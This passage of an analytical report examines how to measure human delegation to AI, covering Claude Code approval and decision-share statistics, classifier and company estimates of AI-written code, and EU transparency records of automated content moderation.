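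Minutes are a poor unit for a long series. Anthropic sells a mode that produces text 2.5 times as fast, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on producing text would take 18 minutes in that mode. Agents that split a job among several copies of themselves also finish sooner. Duration also has little to do with what is at stake. The loan office's software might refuse an applicant in two seconds, while a coding agent might spend 50 minutes rerunning tests on a minor change.

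*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check, using coding sessions that open-source programmers have agreed to publish, so anyone can read the originals. In the Claude Code sessions, the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes, not far from Anthropic's figure, but the median was about 20 seconds. Faster models could explain the shorter median, since the collection runs to September 2026. The programmers are also an unusual group, with about 16% of all the sessions coming from the code repository of Entire, the company whose logging tool makes the collection possible.

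Counting actions avoids the problem of speed. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) examined 200,000 of its own staff's transcripts. Between February and August 2025, the average longest run of actions without human input in a transcript rose from 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. In the February 2026 study, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August to 3.3 in December. The August 2025 figure is 4.1 turns in the first study and 5.4 interventions in the second, so the two evidently count different things and can't be joined into one decline.

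### Approvals and interruptions

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they switched to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 used it in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

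Experienced users seem to supervise less according to the approval figures but more according to the interruption figures. Both can be true because refusing an action and interrupting the agent serve much the same purpose. If an agent takes ten actions and the seventh is a mistake, one user might approve the first six and refuse the seventh, while another lets the agent run, watches the screen, and interrupts at the seventh. Both catch the error at the same point, but the data show manual approval without an interruption for the first user and automatic approval with an interruption for the second. Anthropic concludes that experienced users are changing how they supervise and have not necessarily stopped supervising.

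That is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns (9% × 32%).

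Longer turns also give people more chances to interrupt. If newcomers' turns average 10 actions and experienced users' turns average 20:

Newcomers: 5 interruptions in 100 turns, or 1,000 actions = 5 per 1,000 actions

Experienced users: 9 interruptions in 100 turns, or 2,000 actions = 4.5 per 1,000 actions

The rate per turn nearly doubles while the rate per action falls slightly.

The comparison by experience also has a selection problem. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Following the same users over time would show whether their use of it changed.

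Most corrections happen between turns, so neither measure counts them. Baumann and colleagues had a model label each new prompt according to whether the user was correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Users did one of these after about 46% of prompts and interrupted in 4.5% of turns, so interruptions are less than a tenth of the visible pushback. Anthropic found that Claude asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, but Baumann and colleagues found questions in only about 3% of turns, which is less than the interruption rate. The difference may arise because Baumann and colleagues appear to count only questions that Claude asks through a built-in form.

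Some supervision happens before the agent starts. In the interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), some software practitioners described staying involved during the work, and one described blocking certain directories and commands in advance. A session with well-chosen limits and no interruptions may be under tighter control than one with many interruptions. Manual approval may also involve no real review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that developers who find monitoring more demanding agree more strongly that they approve code they don't fully understand. A log would be more useful if it included how long each approval took and how often people edited or rejected the agent's proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists both as evidence.

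### When the default changes

An approval share also depends on the software's default setting. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that a developer can deliberately choose how autonomous an agent is, separately from what the agent is capable of. Suppose that of every 100 users, 30 would choose automatic approval whatever the default, 10 would choose manual approval, and 60 would keep the default. Then 90 would use automatic approval if it were the default, but only 30 would if the default were manual.

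Manual default: 30% use automatic approval

Automatic default: 30% + 60% = 90%

The share triples without any change in what people want. In the Census Bureau's survey, the breaks came from new wording that changed the answers while the firms stayed the same. Here more actions do go ahead without a person's approval, so the new level describes the work correctly, but it mostly reflects the developer's decision. The interruption rate would probably shift at the same time, because the 60 users could no longer refuse single actions.

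According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the default for new sessions on individual and team plans changed on 14 August 2026, so that Claude Code no longer asks users to approve each action. The approval share therefore no longer reflects a user's choice.

When a developer changes a default setting, it can limit the damage to a data series by keeping a random group of users on the old default for a few months to measure how much the change shifts the figures. It can also publish how many users override the default, whichever way it is set.

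### Agents that businesses build

For agents that other companies run through the API, Anthropic sees individual tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) and cannot reliably join them into sessions. The February study used a model to classify about a million calls, with their surrounding context, by whether a person was involved. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler, where the number of steps makes approving each one less practical.

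Anthropic treats these shares as upper bounds. When its staff checked the model's labels, the labels of "no human involved" were nearly always correct, but the model sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was. This can happen when a request contains human writing that nobody is using to steer the agent, as an applicant's covering letter might in the loan office. The shares can also miss human involvement, because Anthropic cannot see an officer review the recommendation later in another program. The 73% is therefore a ceiling only on the involvement that shows in the requests, and the true share could be higher or lower.

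Every call counts equally, as in the Economic Index's API figures, so long coding jobs carry more weight. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible.

### Who makes the decisions

In June 2026, Anthropic published a measure much closer to delegation as defined here. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model lists the meaningful decisions in each session and sorts them into planning (the goal, the general approach and the test of when the job is finished) and execution (details such as the files to edit, the code itself and the commands). It then attributes each decision to the user or to Claude.

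In a hypothetical session, an analyst at a loan office asks a coding agent to write a program that flags applications without proof of income.

| Decision | Type | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Flag applications that lack proof of income | Planning | Analyst |
| Check only loans above £20,000 | Planning | Analyst |
| Accept a bank statement in place of a payslip | Planning | AI |
| Finish when last month's files come out right | Planning | Analyst |
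| Write the program in Python | Execution | Analyst |
| Recognise documents by their headings, not their file names | Execution | AI |
| Put the checks in a separate file | Execution | AI |
| Save the results as a spreadsheet | Execution | AI |
| Choose the commands that test the program | Execution | AI |

Analyst's share of planning: 3/4 = 75%

Analyst's share of execution: 1/5 = 20%

The averages across real sessions were about 70% and 20%. This suggests that people who work with a coding agent still mostly decide what it should do and let the agent decide how to do it.

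Baumann and colleagues' session data give some independent support. In 14.7% of user interruptions, the agent had just finished a plan, although finishing a plan makes up only 0.1% of all actions. People seem to step in just before the agent carries out a plan, though the software also makes that a convenient moment to object.

The percentages depend on how finely the model divides a session into decisions. If it split the bank-statement decision in two, which documents to accept and how recent they must be, the analyst's share of planning would drop from 75% to 60% (3/5). Every decision also counts the same, even though applicants would care about the bank statements and not at all about the spreadsheet.

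Averaging adds another difficulty, because each session gets its own share however many decisions it contains. Take one short session and one long one:

Short session: the person makes 2 of 2 planning decisions = 100%

Long session: the person makes 8 of 20 = 40%

Average of the two sessions: 70%

All planning decisions together: 10/22 ≈ 45%

The AI could therefore be making most of the planning decisions even with an average of 70%, if it makes a larger share of them in long sessions. Reporting the pooled share beside the average would show whether the AI makes most of the decisions overall.

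Choices that the AI prepares are harder to classify. In the February study, 35% of the stops Claude initiated were to offer the user a choice between approaches. If the analyst picks the second of three options, a classifier will presumably credit the analyst with the decision, though Claude decided which three to offer. Someone who always took the first option would still appear to be in charge of planning.

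The June study also counted actions per prompt, which averaged around 10. The figure was about 8 in sessions where the user made over 80% of execution decisions and about 16 where Claude made over 80% of planning decisions. It was also higher for people who understood the task better, at about 5 for novices and 12 for experts. Much of that gap comes from other differences in the work and the users. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of task, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step on the five-point expertise scale added 9%, or about 41% from bottom to top (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41), compared with the raw 140%. Even so, a rise in actions per prompt could mean that people are giving up the planning or that they are getting better at directing the work, so the measure needs to be read alongside the decision shares.

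### Repeating the measure, and taking it beyond code

Anthropic could repeat the measure every year, but each new classifier could break the series, as happened with the automation share. Checking classifiers against a fixed set of human-labelled sessions may not work here, because Anthropic warns that coding sessions may be too long and complicated for people to label reliably. It instead compared its classifiers with a stronger model, and they agreed on the majority of sessions. That level of agreement is a modest standard for detecting a drift of a point or two a year. Telemetry provides a better check for some labels, although it does not record who had an idea. Over 90% of the sessions that the classifier marked as creating or modifying code showed code changes in the telemetry.

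The results also depend on the instructions given to the judge. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model required to judge every conversation will do so, even when the conversation contains little evidence. Staff withheld all the answers to one question from an outside group because they suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading categories. A decision classifier should therefore be allowed to answer "unclear", and Anthropic should publish how often it does.

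Even if the classifier made no mistakes, the boundary between planning and execution could shift over time. In 2036 the loan office's director might type only "bring defaults down by a tenth" and leave the lending criteria to the agent. The classifier could count the goal as planning and the criteria as execution, so the human share of planning would stay high even though people were deciding less. Tracking a fixed list of decisions every year would guard against this. For lending, the list might cover who set the income threshold, who chose which documents count, and who settled the borderline cases.

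The nearest evidence outside coding comes from *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). For this study, a model rated about 250,000 Claude.ai chats from April and May 2026 on a five-step scale from the AI acting alone to complete human control. In 72% of the chats, the human led and the AI assisted. The AI acted alone or with minimal human input in 18%, but this share was 4.9% for personal medical guidance and 58.7% for making presentations. The study shows that human control can be measured in ordinary work.

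The measured level also depends heavily on the questions asked. Anthropic's automation share for chat was 44% in February, while Shao and colleagues found 18% on the same website a few months later. Shao and colleagues refined each of their questions on ten public conversations, a very small test, until the model's labels matched their own. They also left out Claude Code and Cowork, where people hand over the most.

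Programming may also be a misleading guide to other work. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, so it is fairly safe to skip approvals and step in only when something breaks. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance can take much more effort. Few interruptions in those fields could mean either that the agent is doing well or that people can't tell whether it is.

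### Runs without a user

All the Claude Code figures describe interactive sessions, in which a person is present to type. The June study excludes programs that call Claude Code automatically and single commands that run to the end without a conversation. Anthropic calls such use "a substantial share of activity" and says measuring it is a priority.

Leaving it out can push the trend the wrong way. Suppose that people make 70% of planning decisions on average across 100 sessions, but only 40% in the 30 that they delegate most. If those 30 become unattended runs, the average for the remaining 70 rises:

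(100 × 70% − 30 × 40%) ÷ 70 ≈ 83%

People would seem to have taken back control when they had in fact stopped attending.

It's also getting harder to tell whether a user is present. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) notes that when one agent starts another, its instructions may look just like messages a person typed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, checked 100 such messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes, so the problem seems small so far. If it grows, a turn-based measure would record an agent's check on another agent as human supervision.

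Extending such measures to other companies' agents looks feasible. Baumann and colleagues already collect sessions from eight widely used agents, and the University of Washington's *SyFI Trace Atlas* uses recorded traces to compute how long requests take for each provider.

The loan office's 900 automatic decisions a month, though, involve no session to record. The directors planned the system once, and every application since has gone through without a prompt, an approval or an interruption. A log of unattended runs could still include the date a person last changed the instructions and the number of decisions the software has made since.

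## The share of code written by AI

Most logs of coding agents stay with the companies that run them, but a lot of the code agents write is public. Open-source programmers keep their work on GitHub, a website that stores every saved change (a commit) with its date and the account that made it. Researchers can therefore estimate how much code AI wrote in a given year without asking anyone, even years later. The figures companies announce for their own code are higher and harder to interpret.

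### How researchers recognise AI-written code

The most detailed estimate comes from Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, published in *Science*. They trained a classifier to distinguish AI-written from human-written functions in Python, a widely used programming language. A function is a self-contained block of code that does one job, such as calculating a monthly loan repayment.

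1. The researchers collected functions that people had certainly written. They took code from 2018, before capable models existed, and added later examples from a family of hand-written test sets called HumanEval, because programming styles change.
2. A language model described each function in English, including its inputs and outputs.
3. A second model wrote a new function from that description, so each human function gained an AI-written twin that did the same job.
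4. GraphCodeBERT, a model already trained on code, converted every function into a list of numbers, and a classifier learned to separate the two groups.

Without AI-written twins of the human functions, the classifier might have learned which tasks people give to AI instead of how AI writes code. In an earlier version of the paper, released as a preprint, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) used about 4,000 human functions, with twins from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. On functions held back from training, the classifier had an AUC of 0.96, which means that, given one AI function and one human function at random, it rates the AI one as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time.

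The researchers then ran the classifier on 5 million functions from about 31 million commits that 160,097 developers made from 2019 through 2024. Of these developers, 100,097 were in the United States. The rest came from random samples of 2,000 developers per year in each of five other countries.

By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States. The data stop at that point, but the study's abstract, published in January 2026, introduces the figure with "currently". Complexity Science Hub, the researchers' institute, gives both "early 2025" and the last quarter of 2024 in its announcement, *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. Anthropic released Claude Code about two months after the data end, so the 29% describes a period when programmers mostly used chatbots and autocomplete.

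The US share was around 5% in 2022. At the end of 2024, France was at 24%, Germany at 23%, India at 20%, Russia at 15% and China at 12%. The Chinese figure is the least certain, because many programmers there use Gitee, a rival to GitHub, and those on GitHub may not be typical of Chinese programmers.

### What changed between the two versions

| | Preprint, 2025 | *Science*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 80 million | 31 million |
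| Functions classified | 31 million | 5 million |
| Developers | about 200,000 | 160,097 |
| US share at the end of 2024 | 30.1% | 29% |
| Share among the newest US users | 41% | 37% |
| Rise in commits at the US share | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Yearly value of AI-written code in the US | $9.6–14.4 billion | $23–38 billion |

The estimated US share barely changed even though the researchers classified only about a sixth as many functions, which is reassuring about its level. The estimated effect on output and the dollar value are much less settled. The effect on output grew by half, and the dollar value more than doubled, partly because the researchers also raised their estimate of what American employers spend on coding work.

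To estimate the effect on output, Daniotti and colleagues compared each developer's commits across quarters. An increase in AI use from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits per quarter. Experienced developers accounted for all of the gain, and their commits rose by 6.2%. Early-career developers used AI for more of their code but showed no statistically significant gain. The comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, because a developer who starts a busy new project might both commit more and use more AI. Errors in measuring each person's AI use also probably make the estimate too low.

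Taken together, the two main results suggest that AI mostly replaced code that people would otherwise have written. If total output was 100 before AI and the number of functions per commit stayed the same:

Total output with AI: 100 × 1.036 = 103.6

Written by people: 103.6 × 71% ≈ 73.6

People would then be writing about a quarter less code than before. This drop can't be inferred from the 29% alone, because the share would be the same if people had kept writing 100 and AI had added about 41 (41 ÷ 141 ≈ 29%).

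### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector misses some AI code and wrongly flags some human code, so the share it flags is not the share that AI wrote. The flagged functions consist of the AI functions that it catches and the human functions that it mistakes for AI:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives the correction that Daniotti and colleagues use throughout:

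true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Suppose that a detector flags 35% of functions, catches 90% of AI code and wrongly flags 5% of human code:

(35% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 30/85 ≈ 35%

The two kinds of mistake cancel out only at this level. If the same detector flagged 5% of functions, the true share would be zero, and if it flagged 80%, the true share would be about 88%.

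The correction makes it possible to estimate a share from a detector that nobody should trust to judge a single programmer. But it works only while the two error rates are right, and researchers measure those on examples whose authors they know. Suppose that new models write code more like a person's and the detection rate falls to 70%, while the true share stays the same. The detector now flags fewer functions:

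35.3% × 70% + 64.7% × 5% ≈ 27.9%

Researchers who don't know about the change would still use the old 90%:

(27.9% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) ≈ 27%

The published share would fall from 35% to 27% even though AI was writing as much code as before. Measuring the new detection rate of 70% and using it in the calculation would bring the published share back to 35%.

The estimate can also be too high, because programmers who learn from AI-written code may start to write like AI. If that doubled the false positive rate to 10%, with the detection rate still at 90%, an uncorrected estimate would be 39%. The false positive rate matters most while AI writes little of the code, because people write nearly all the functions. As AI's share approaches 100%, the estimate depends almost entirely on the detection rate.

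Daniotti and colleagues tested their classifier on code from models released after their data ended and on code from real chatbot conversations. It still worked but was somewhat less accurate, and retraining it on the newer models' code improved its accuracy. The newer models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and o3, according to the replication files, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026). All four date from 2024 or 2025, so anyone who extends the series to the end of 2026 will need to measure the detection rate again.

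Retraining the detector doesn't have to break the series, because GitHub keeps the old code. Researchers can run each new detector on every year since 2019, much as NOAA recalculated its index back to 1979. This is an advantage over surveys and chat logs. The code is public, so outsiders can do the same. Some projects disappear over time, but that seems a small problem by comparison.

Code known to be written by humans will become harder to find. Any function on GitHub in 2018 was certain to be free of AI, but by 2026 that is true of almost none. A detector that compares AI code from 2036 with human code from 2018 may partly be picking up changes in how code is written over those years. A research group could pay a few hundred programmers every year to write functions under supervision, without AI, and use these to measure the detector's false positive rate. This would be cheap, but somebody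 would have to keep doing it, because a year's sample can't be collected later.

The study's other weakness is that it covers only open-source projects and only Python, which accounts for about 17% of the code on GitHub. The researchers point out that their 29% is close to what Microsoft and Amazon have claimed for their own code, but this is weak support because the companies' figures may count something quite different.

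### What companies count

A company can calculate the share of its code written by AI in several ways. Suppose that in one week a software team's AI tools write 600 lines that go into the finished product, and its programmers type 400. Non-AI tools generate another 500 lines. The AI also writes 3,000 lines of scripts that the team runs once and throws away, and the programmers write 100 lines of such scripts. The team adds the product code in 20 changes, and AI contributes to 18 of them.

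| What the team counts | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| All lines added to the product | 600/1,500 | 40% |
| The same, without automatically generated lines | 600/1,000 | 60% |
| Lines written by people or AI, including throwaway scripts | 3,600/4,100 | 88% |
| Changes with any AI contribution | 18/20 | 90% |

All four figures are correct for the same week. A fifth method, common with autocomplete tools, is to count the suggestions that programmers accept. This counts text as AI-written even though the programmer might have typed it anyway or might delete it a minute later.

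Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that engineers must approve this code. Approval shows that a person accepted the code, but not how carefully they read it. The term "new code" also doesn't specify whether Google counts lines, characters or whole changes, or how it counts AI-generated code that an engineer has half rewritten.

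Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is the share of lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude. Its leaders' higher estimate, 90% or more, includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from automatic tools rather than people.

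The footnote answers an earlier complaint. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that autumn he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, before adding that it applied to many teams and not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the claim. Drawing partly on private conversations with employees, its author guessed that the company-wide share of merged lines was more like 50%, and that including everything useful, even scripts that run once, would bring it closer to 90%. If half of merged lines were AI-written and AI wrote all the throwaway scripts, four throwaway lines for every merged line would be enough to reach 90%:

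(50 + 400) / (100 + 400) = 90%

Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish a number with an exact definition, and eight months later the company largely did, but outsiders still can't check it. A more recent headline figure may not measure the same thing. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an October article on Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, refers to Claude's code, which may be only part of the company's code.

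Surveys add two more definitions. EconoTimes reports that 979 respondents to a survey by the software company Sonar estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Everyone in that survey had used AI at work in the past year, so the average leaves out programmers who never use it. In a survey for New Relic, another software company, 67% of 200 American technology managers estimated that AI had generated or significantly refactored (restructured) between 51% and 75% of their organisations' weekly code output. These managers may have little direct knowledge of how much of the code AI produced.

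| Code covered | Date | AI share | Who judges authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Python functions, US | End of 2024 | 29% | A classifier |
| Code by Sonar's respondents | 2025 | 42% | The programmers, from memory |
| Merged lines at Anthropic | Autumn 2025 | about 50% | Redwood Research, as a guess |
| New code at Google | April 2026 | 75% | The company |
| Merged lines at Anthropic | May 2026 | over 80% | The company's tracing software |

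The smooth curve these figures form in date order is meaningless, because each point covers different programmers and uses a different definition of authorship. The later points also come from companies that build and sell the most advanced models. Google's two figures, 50% and 75%, probably show a real increase, since the company presumably measured both in the same way. The two figures for Anthropic don't show a real increase, because one is an outsider's guess.

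Even a perfect series from one company would not show whether people were writing less. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If 20% of that did not come from Claude:

8 × 20% = 1.6

If Claude's share were exactly 80%, each engineer would be merging 1.6 times as much non-Claude code as their entire output in 2024. The true number is lower, because Claude's share is above 80% and some of the remaining code comes from automatic tools. At a 90% share, the number would be 0.8. People could therefore be writing about as much code as they used to even with a share this high, whereas the 29% share in the Daniotti study went with a fall of about a quarter in the amount people wrote. Anyone who publishes AI's share of code should also publish the total amount of code, so that readers can distinguish work that AI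 took over from work that nobody did before.

The total is also a flawed measure, because results don't grow in proportion to lines of code. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research argued in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI lets them easily produce a lot of code of very low value.

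### Counting the signatures of agents

Many coding agents label their commits. Claude Code, for example, normally adds a line to the commit message that names Claude as co-author, and some other agents commit from their own accounts. Anyone can search GitHub for these labels without using a classifier, and the labels rarely appear on code written without AI.

Counts of commits labelled as AI-written miss a great deal of AI-written code. A programmer who copies code from a chat window or accepts autocomplete suggestions leaves no label. Users can turn the label off, and some projects combine many commits into one and discard the original messages. Outsiders also cannot see employers' private code. The count depends on software defaults, as the approval figures for Claude Code did, so one agent developer could halve it by no longer adding the label. Labels also overcount AI-written code, though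 by less, because a label covers the whole commit even if a person wrote most of it.

Turning the count of labelled commits into a share requires the total number of commits, which is growing fast. Anthropic reports that GitHub recorded roughly one billion commits in 2025, about 19 million a week, and 275 million a week by mid-2026. A million labelled commits a week would have been about 5% of the total in 2025 and less than 0.4% by mid-2026. The number of labelled commits could therefore rise tenfold while their share fell.

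The totals also give a rough check on the labels. If people still made as many commits without AI as all users together made in 2025, those would be only 7% of the 2026 total:

19/275 ≈ 7%

The other 93% of commits must come from something new, most likely agents, although some will come from automated scripts and new users. Agents may also commit after every small step where a person would commit once a day, so that 93% could be a much smaller share of the code. Still, if only a few per cent of commits in mid-2026 were labelled as the work of agents, the labels would almost certainly be missing most agent commits.

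Labels and classifiers are most useful together. Labelled commits provide new examples of code by current models, which researchers could use to measure a classifier's detection rate every month. They could then use the classifier to estimate how much of the unlabelled code is also AI-written. The examples would need some checking, because people edit an agent's code before they commit it. The coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collect could help, since they record what the agent wrote and what the person changed.

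### The same method applied to prose

The correction formula can also be applied to press releases, job adverts or scientific abstracts. Researchers can use texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the human examples and have models write the counterparts. The results are less reliable than for code, because people use AI to polish their own drafts and also rewrite AI drafts, so human and AI text are hard to separate. People also pick up phrases from the AI text they read, which can raise the detector's false positive rate. If AI wrote 10% of a set of documents and the detector caught 80% of those, a rise in the false positive rate from 2% to 5% would push the estimate to about 13% if the correction still assumed 2%. The link to delegation is also weaker. The count would include a loan officer who decides a case alone and has a chatbot phrase the refusal, but miss one who lets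 the chatbot decide and writes the letter unaided.

### When AI writes nearly all the code

The share of code written by AI will saturate sooner than most adoption rates. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Pichai said the percentage had lost its relevance at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality instead. Google's reasons are sensible, but a series that depends on a company's goodwill can end if the company loses interest in the measure. Productivity and quality are also poor measures of whether people remain in control, since both could improve while people's understanding of the software declined.

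Programmers could still be in control if AI wrote 100% of the code. For decades, programs called compilers have produced nearly all the low-level instructions that computers run, and programmers have kept control because they could read and change the text the compilers worked from. The comparison holds only in part, because a compiler follows that text exactly, whereas an AI given a one-line request has to settle many questions that the request leaves open.

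Who sets the goal still has to be measured. Anthropic found that people still make most of the planning decisions in coding sessions with a person present, though that could change as models' judgment improves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test on 129 moments when the company's researchers had taken an unproductive direction. Its models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step, and another model, given the session's outcome, judged whether that step was better than the person's. The best model in November 2025 beat the person's choice 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the person's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Because the test measures only whether AI could choose the direction, a log would be needed to measure who actually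 chose it.

Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can be merged. By the company's own analysis, such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat website. But if an engineer who used to review 400 lines of code in an hour must now review eight times as many, the time for each line falls from nine seconds to just over one. A company could still truthfully report that a person had approved every change. As with agent logs, review times and rejection rates would be more informative than approvals.

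The share of code written by AI does not show whether anyone can still maintain that code. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks for no apparent reason, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These two remarks come from one company, but they describe an accumulated dependence on AI. For public projects, researchers could estimate how much code people can still maintain by using GitHub's records to count the files that have at least one active contributor who wrote or reviewed a large part of them. The estimate would be too optimistic, because people put their names to code they have barely read. A company could test its engineers more directly by planting a fault in a copy of its software and timing how long they take to find it without AI.

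## Official records of automated decisions

Google could stop tracking the share of its code written by AI because no law required it to produce the figure. Some records of automated decisions are more secure because the law requires companies and public bodies to file them. These records also count decisions about particular people or their property, so they measure delegation more directly than counts of users, tokens or lines of code do. The largest covers only restrictions on posts, adverts and product listings on online platforms in the European Union.

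### The European database of moderation decisions

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or restricts someone's content must give that person a statement of reasons. It must also send a copy, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The Commission's *API and Schema* lists two compulsory fields on automation. One records, as yes or no, whether software detected the item, and the other whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

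The live counter on the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* has shown 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, with 43% of the decisions fully automated. That percentage is of little use as an indicator because it depends heavily on one company. Maynard finds in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that Google Shopping files the large majority of statements, nearly all about product listings. If Google relabelled those decisions, the EU-wide share could move by tens of percentage points even if no social network changed its practices.

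Researchers therefore look at platforms one at a time. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed the first 100 days of statements from the eight largest social media platforms. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) repeated the analysis on 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. Both studies compared the database with the separate transparency reports that the same platforms must publish.

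| Platform | Database, first 100 days | Database, second half of 2025 | Platform's own reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 92% fully automated | 91% fully automated | 45% of removals automatic (September 2023) |
| Pinterest | 98% partially automated | 99% partially automated | very high share fully automated (second half of 2025) |
| Facebook | 99% partially automated | none fully automated | 94% of removals automatic (April to September 2023) |
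| X | none automated | almost none automated | 37% of actions on content and 74% on accounts automatic (August to October 2023) |

AI models improved a great deal between the two periods, but the figures for TikTok and Pinterest each moved by one point. The platforms may have already automated whatever they could by 2023. Or each company may have chosen a label for its process once and attached it to every statement since. The second explanation is quite likely for some of them, because the figures disagree with the platforms' own reports.

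### What counts as fully automated

The Commission's guidance defines a "fully automated" decision as one where "the entire decision-process was carried out without human intervention". Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci could not find a definition of the decision process, and they think its absence explains much of the variation. Meta has people check the accuracy of its systems, so it may count those people as part of every decision. The researchers would instead call a decision fully automated if nobody looked at the particular post or account. On Meta's possible reading, the loan office's automatic refusals would be only partially automated as long as an officer audited a few each month.

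The choice of definition can matter more than any real trend. In the second half of 2025, TikTok and Pinterest each filed about 169 million of the 630 million statements:

TikTok's fully automated decisions: 91% × 169 million ≈ 154 million, or 24% of all statements

Pinterest's partially automated decisions: 99% × 169 million ≈ 167 million, or 27%

If Pinterest adopted the label that its transparency report suggests, the share of decisions labelled fully automated across the eight platforms would rise by 27 percentage points without any change in the decisions themselves.

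Dates offer a partial check on the labels. X labels nearly all its decisions as manual but made them on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. LinkedIn's statements drop at weekends, as expected if people make the decisions, though its users are also less active then. A platform whose "manual" decisions don't drop at weekends or on public holidays is probably mislabelling them. *FairMon* (2026), which presents a tool for monitoring such data, found that the automated share on Google's app store in December 2025 varied with the weekday and the language of the content.

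Manual decisions also take longer. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) found in *Trading nuance for scale?* that TikTok's typical delay was over 30 days in France, where it detected and decided more cases by hand. They point out that demands for faster moderation encourage more automation, which is a small example of the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

An official record can be incomplete even when companies are legally required to file. In its transparency report for the second half of 2025, YouTube reported taking 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its rules, but the database contains only 170,000. X reported 21 million such actions and filed no statements for them.

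### Decisions that leave no statement

Only restrictions produce a statement, so the database does not record the total number of moderation decisions. Suppose software screens a million posts a day and removes 900, and moderators remove another 100. The database would show 90% of removals as automated. If the platform relaxed its rules and the software removed only 300, the share would fall to 75% (300 of 400), even though the software still screened every post.

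The database is also a poor archive. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission withdraws the daily files after 18 months and keeps them in its own storage, and its dashboard shows totals for only the last five years. An outsider in 2056 who wanted to apply a better definition of automation to the 2026 data, as NOAA did with its old measurements, would need to find someone who had saved a copy. However, when the Commission revised the database's categories in July 2025, it did not change the two automation fields.

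The Act also produces figures on how often decisions are overturned. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports a rate of 39% for 45 million complaints in the second half of 2025. Independent settlement bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Because the Act requires qualified staff to supervise internal appeals, these reversals are some evidence that people can still correct the software.

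People mostly appeal when they think they have a case, so the share of appeals that succeed is not the error rate for all decisions. If users appeal 1% of decisions and win 30% of those appeals, the platform reverses 0.3% of its decisions. The totals also combine appeals against software decisions with appeals against human moderators' decisions. A platform could separate them by adding the outcome of any appeal to its original statement about the decision.

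### Government lists of AI systems

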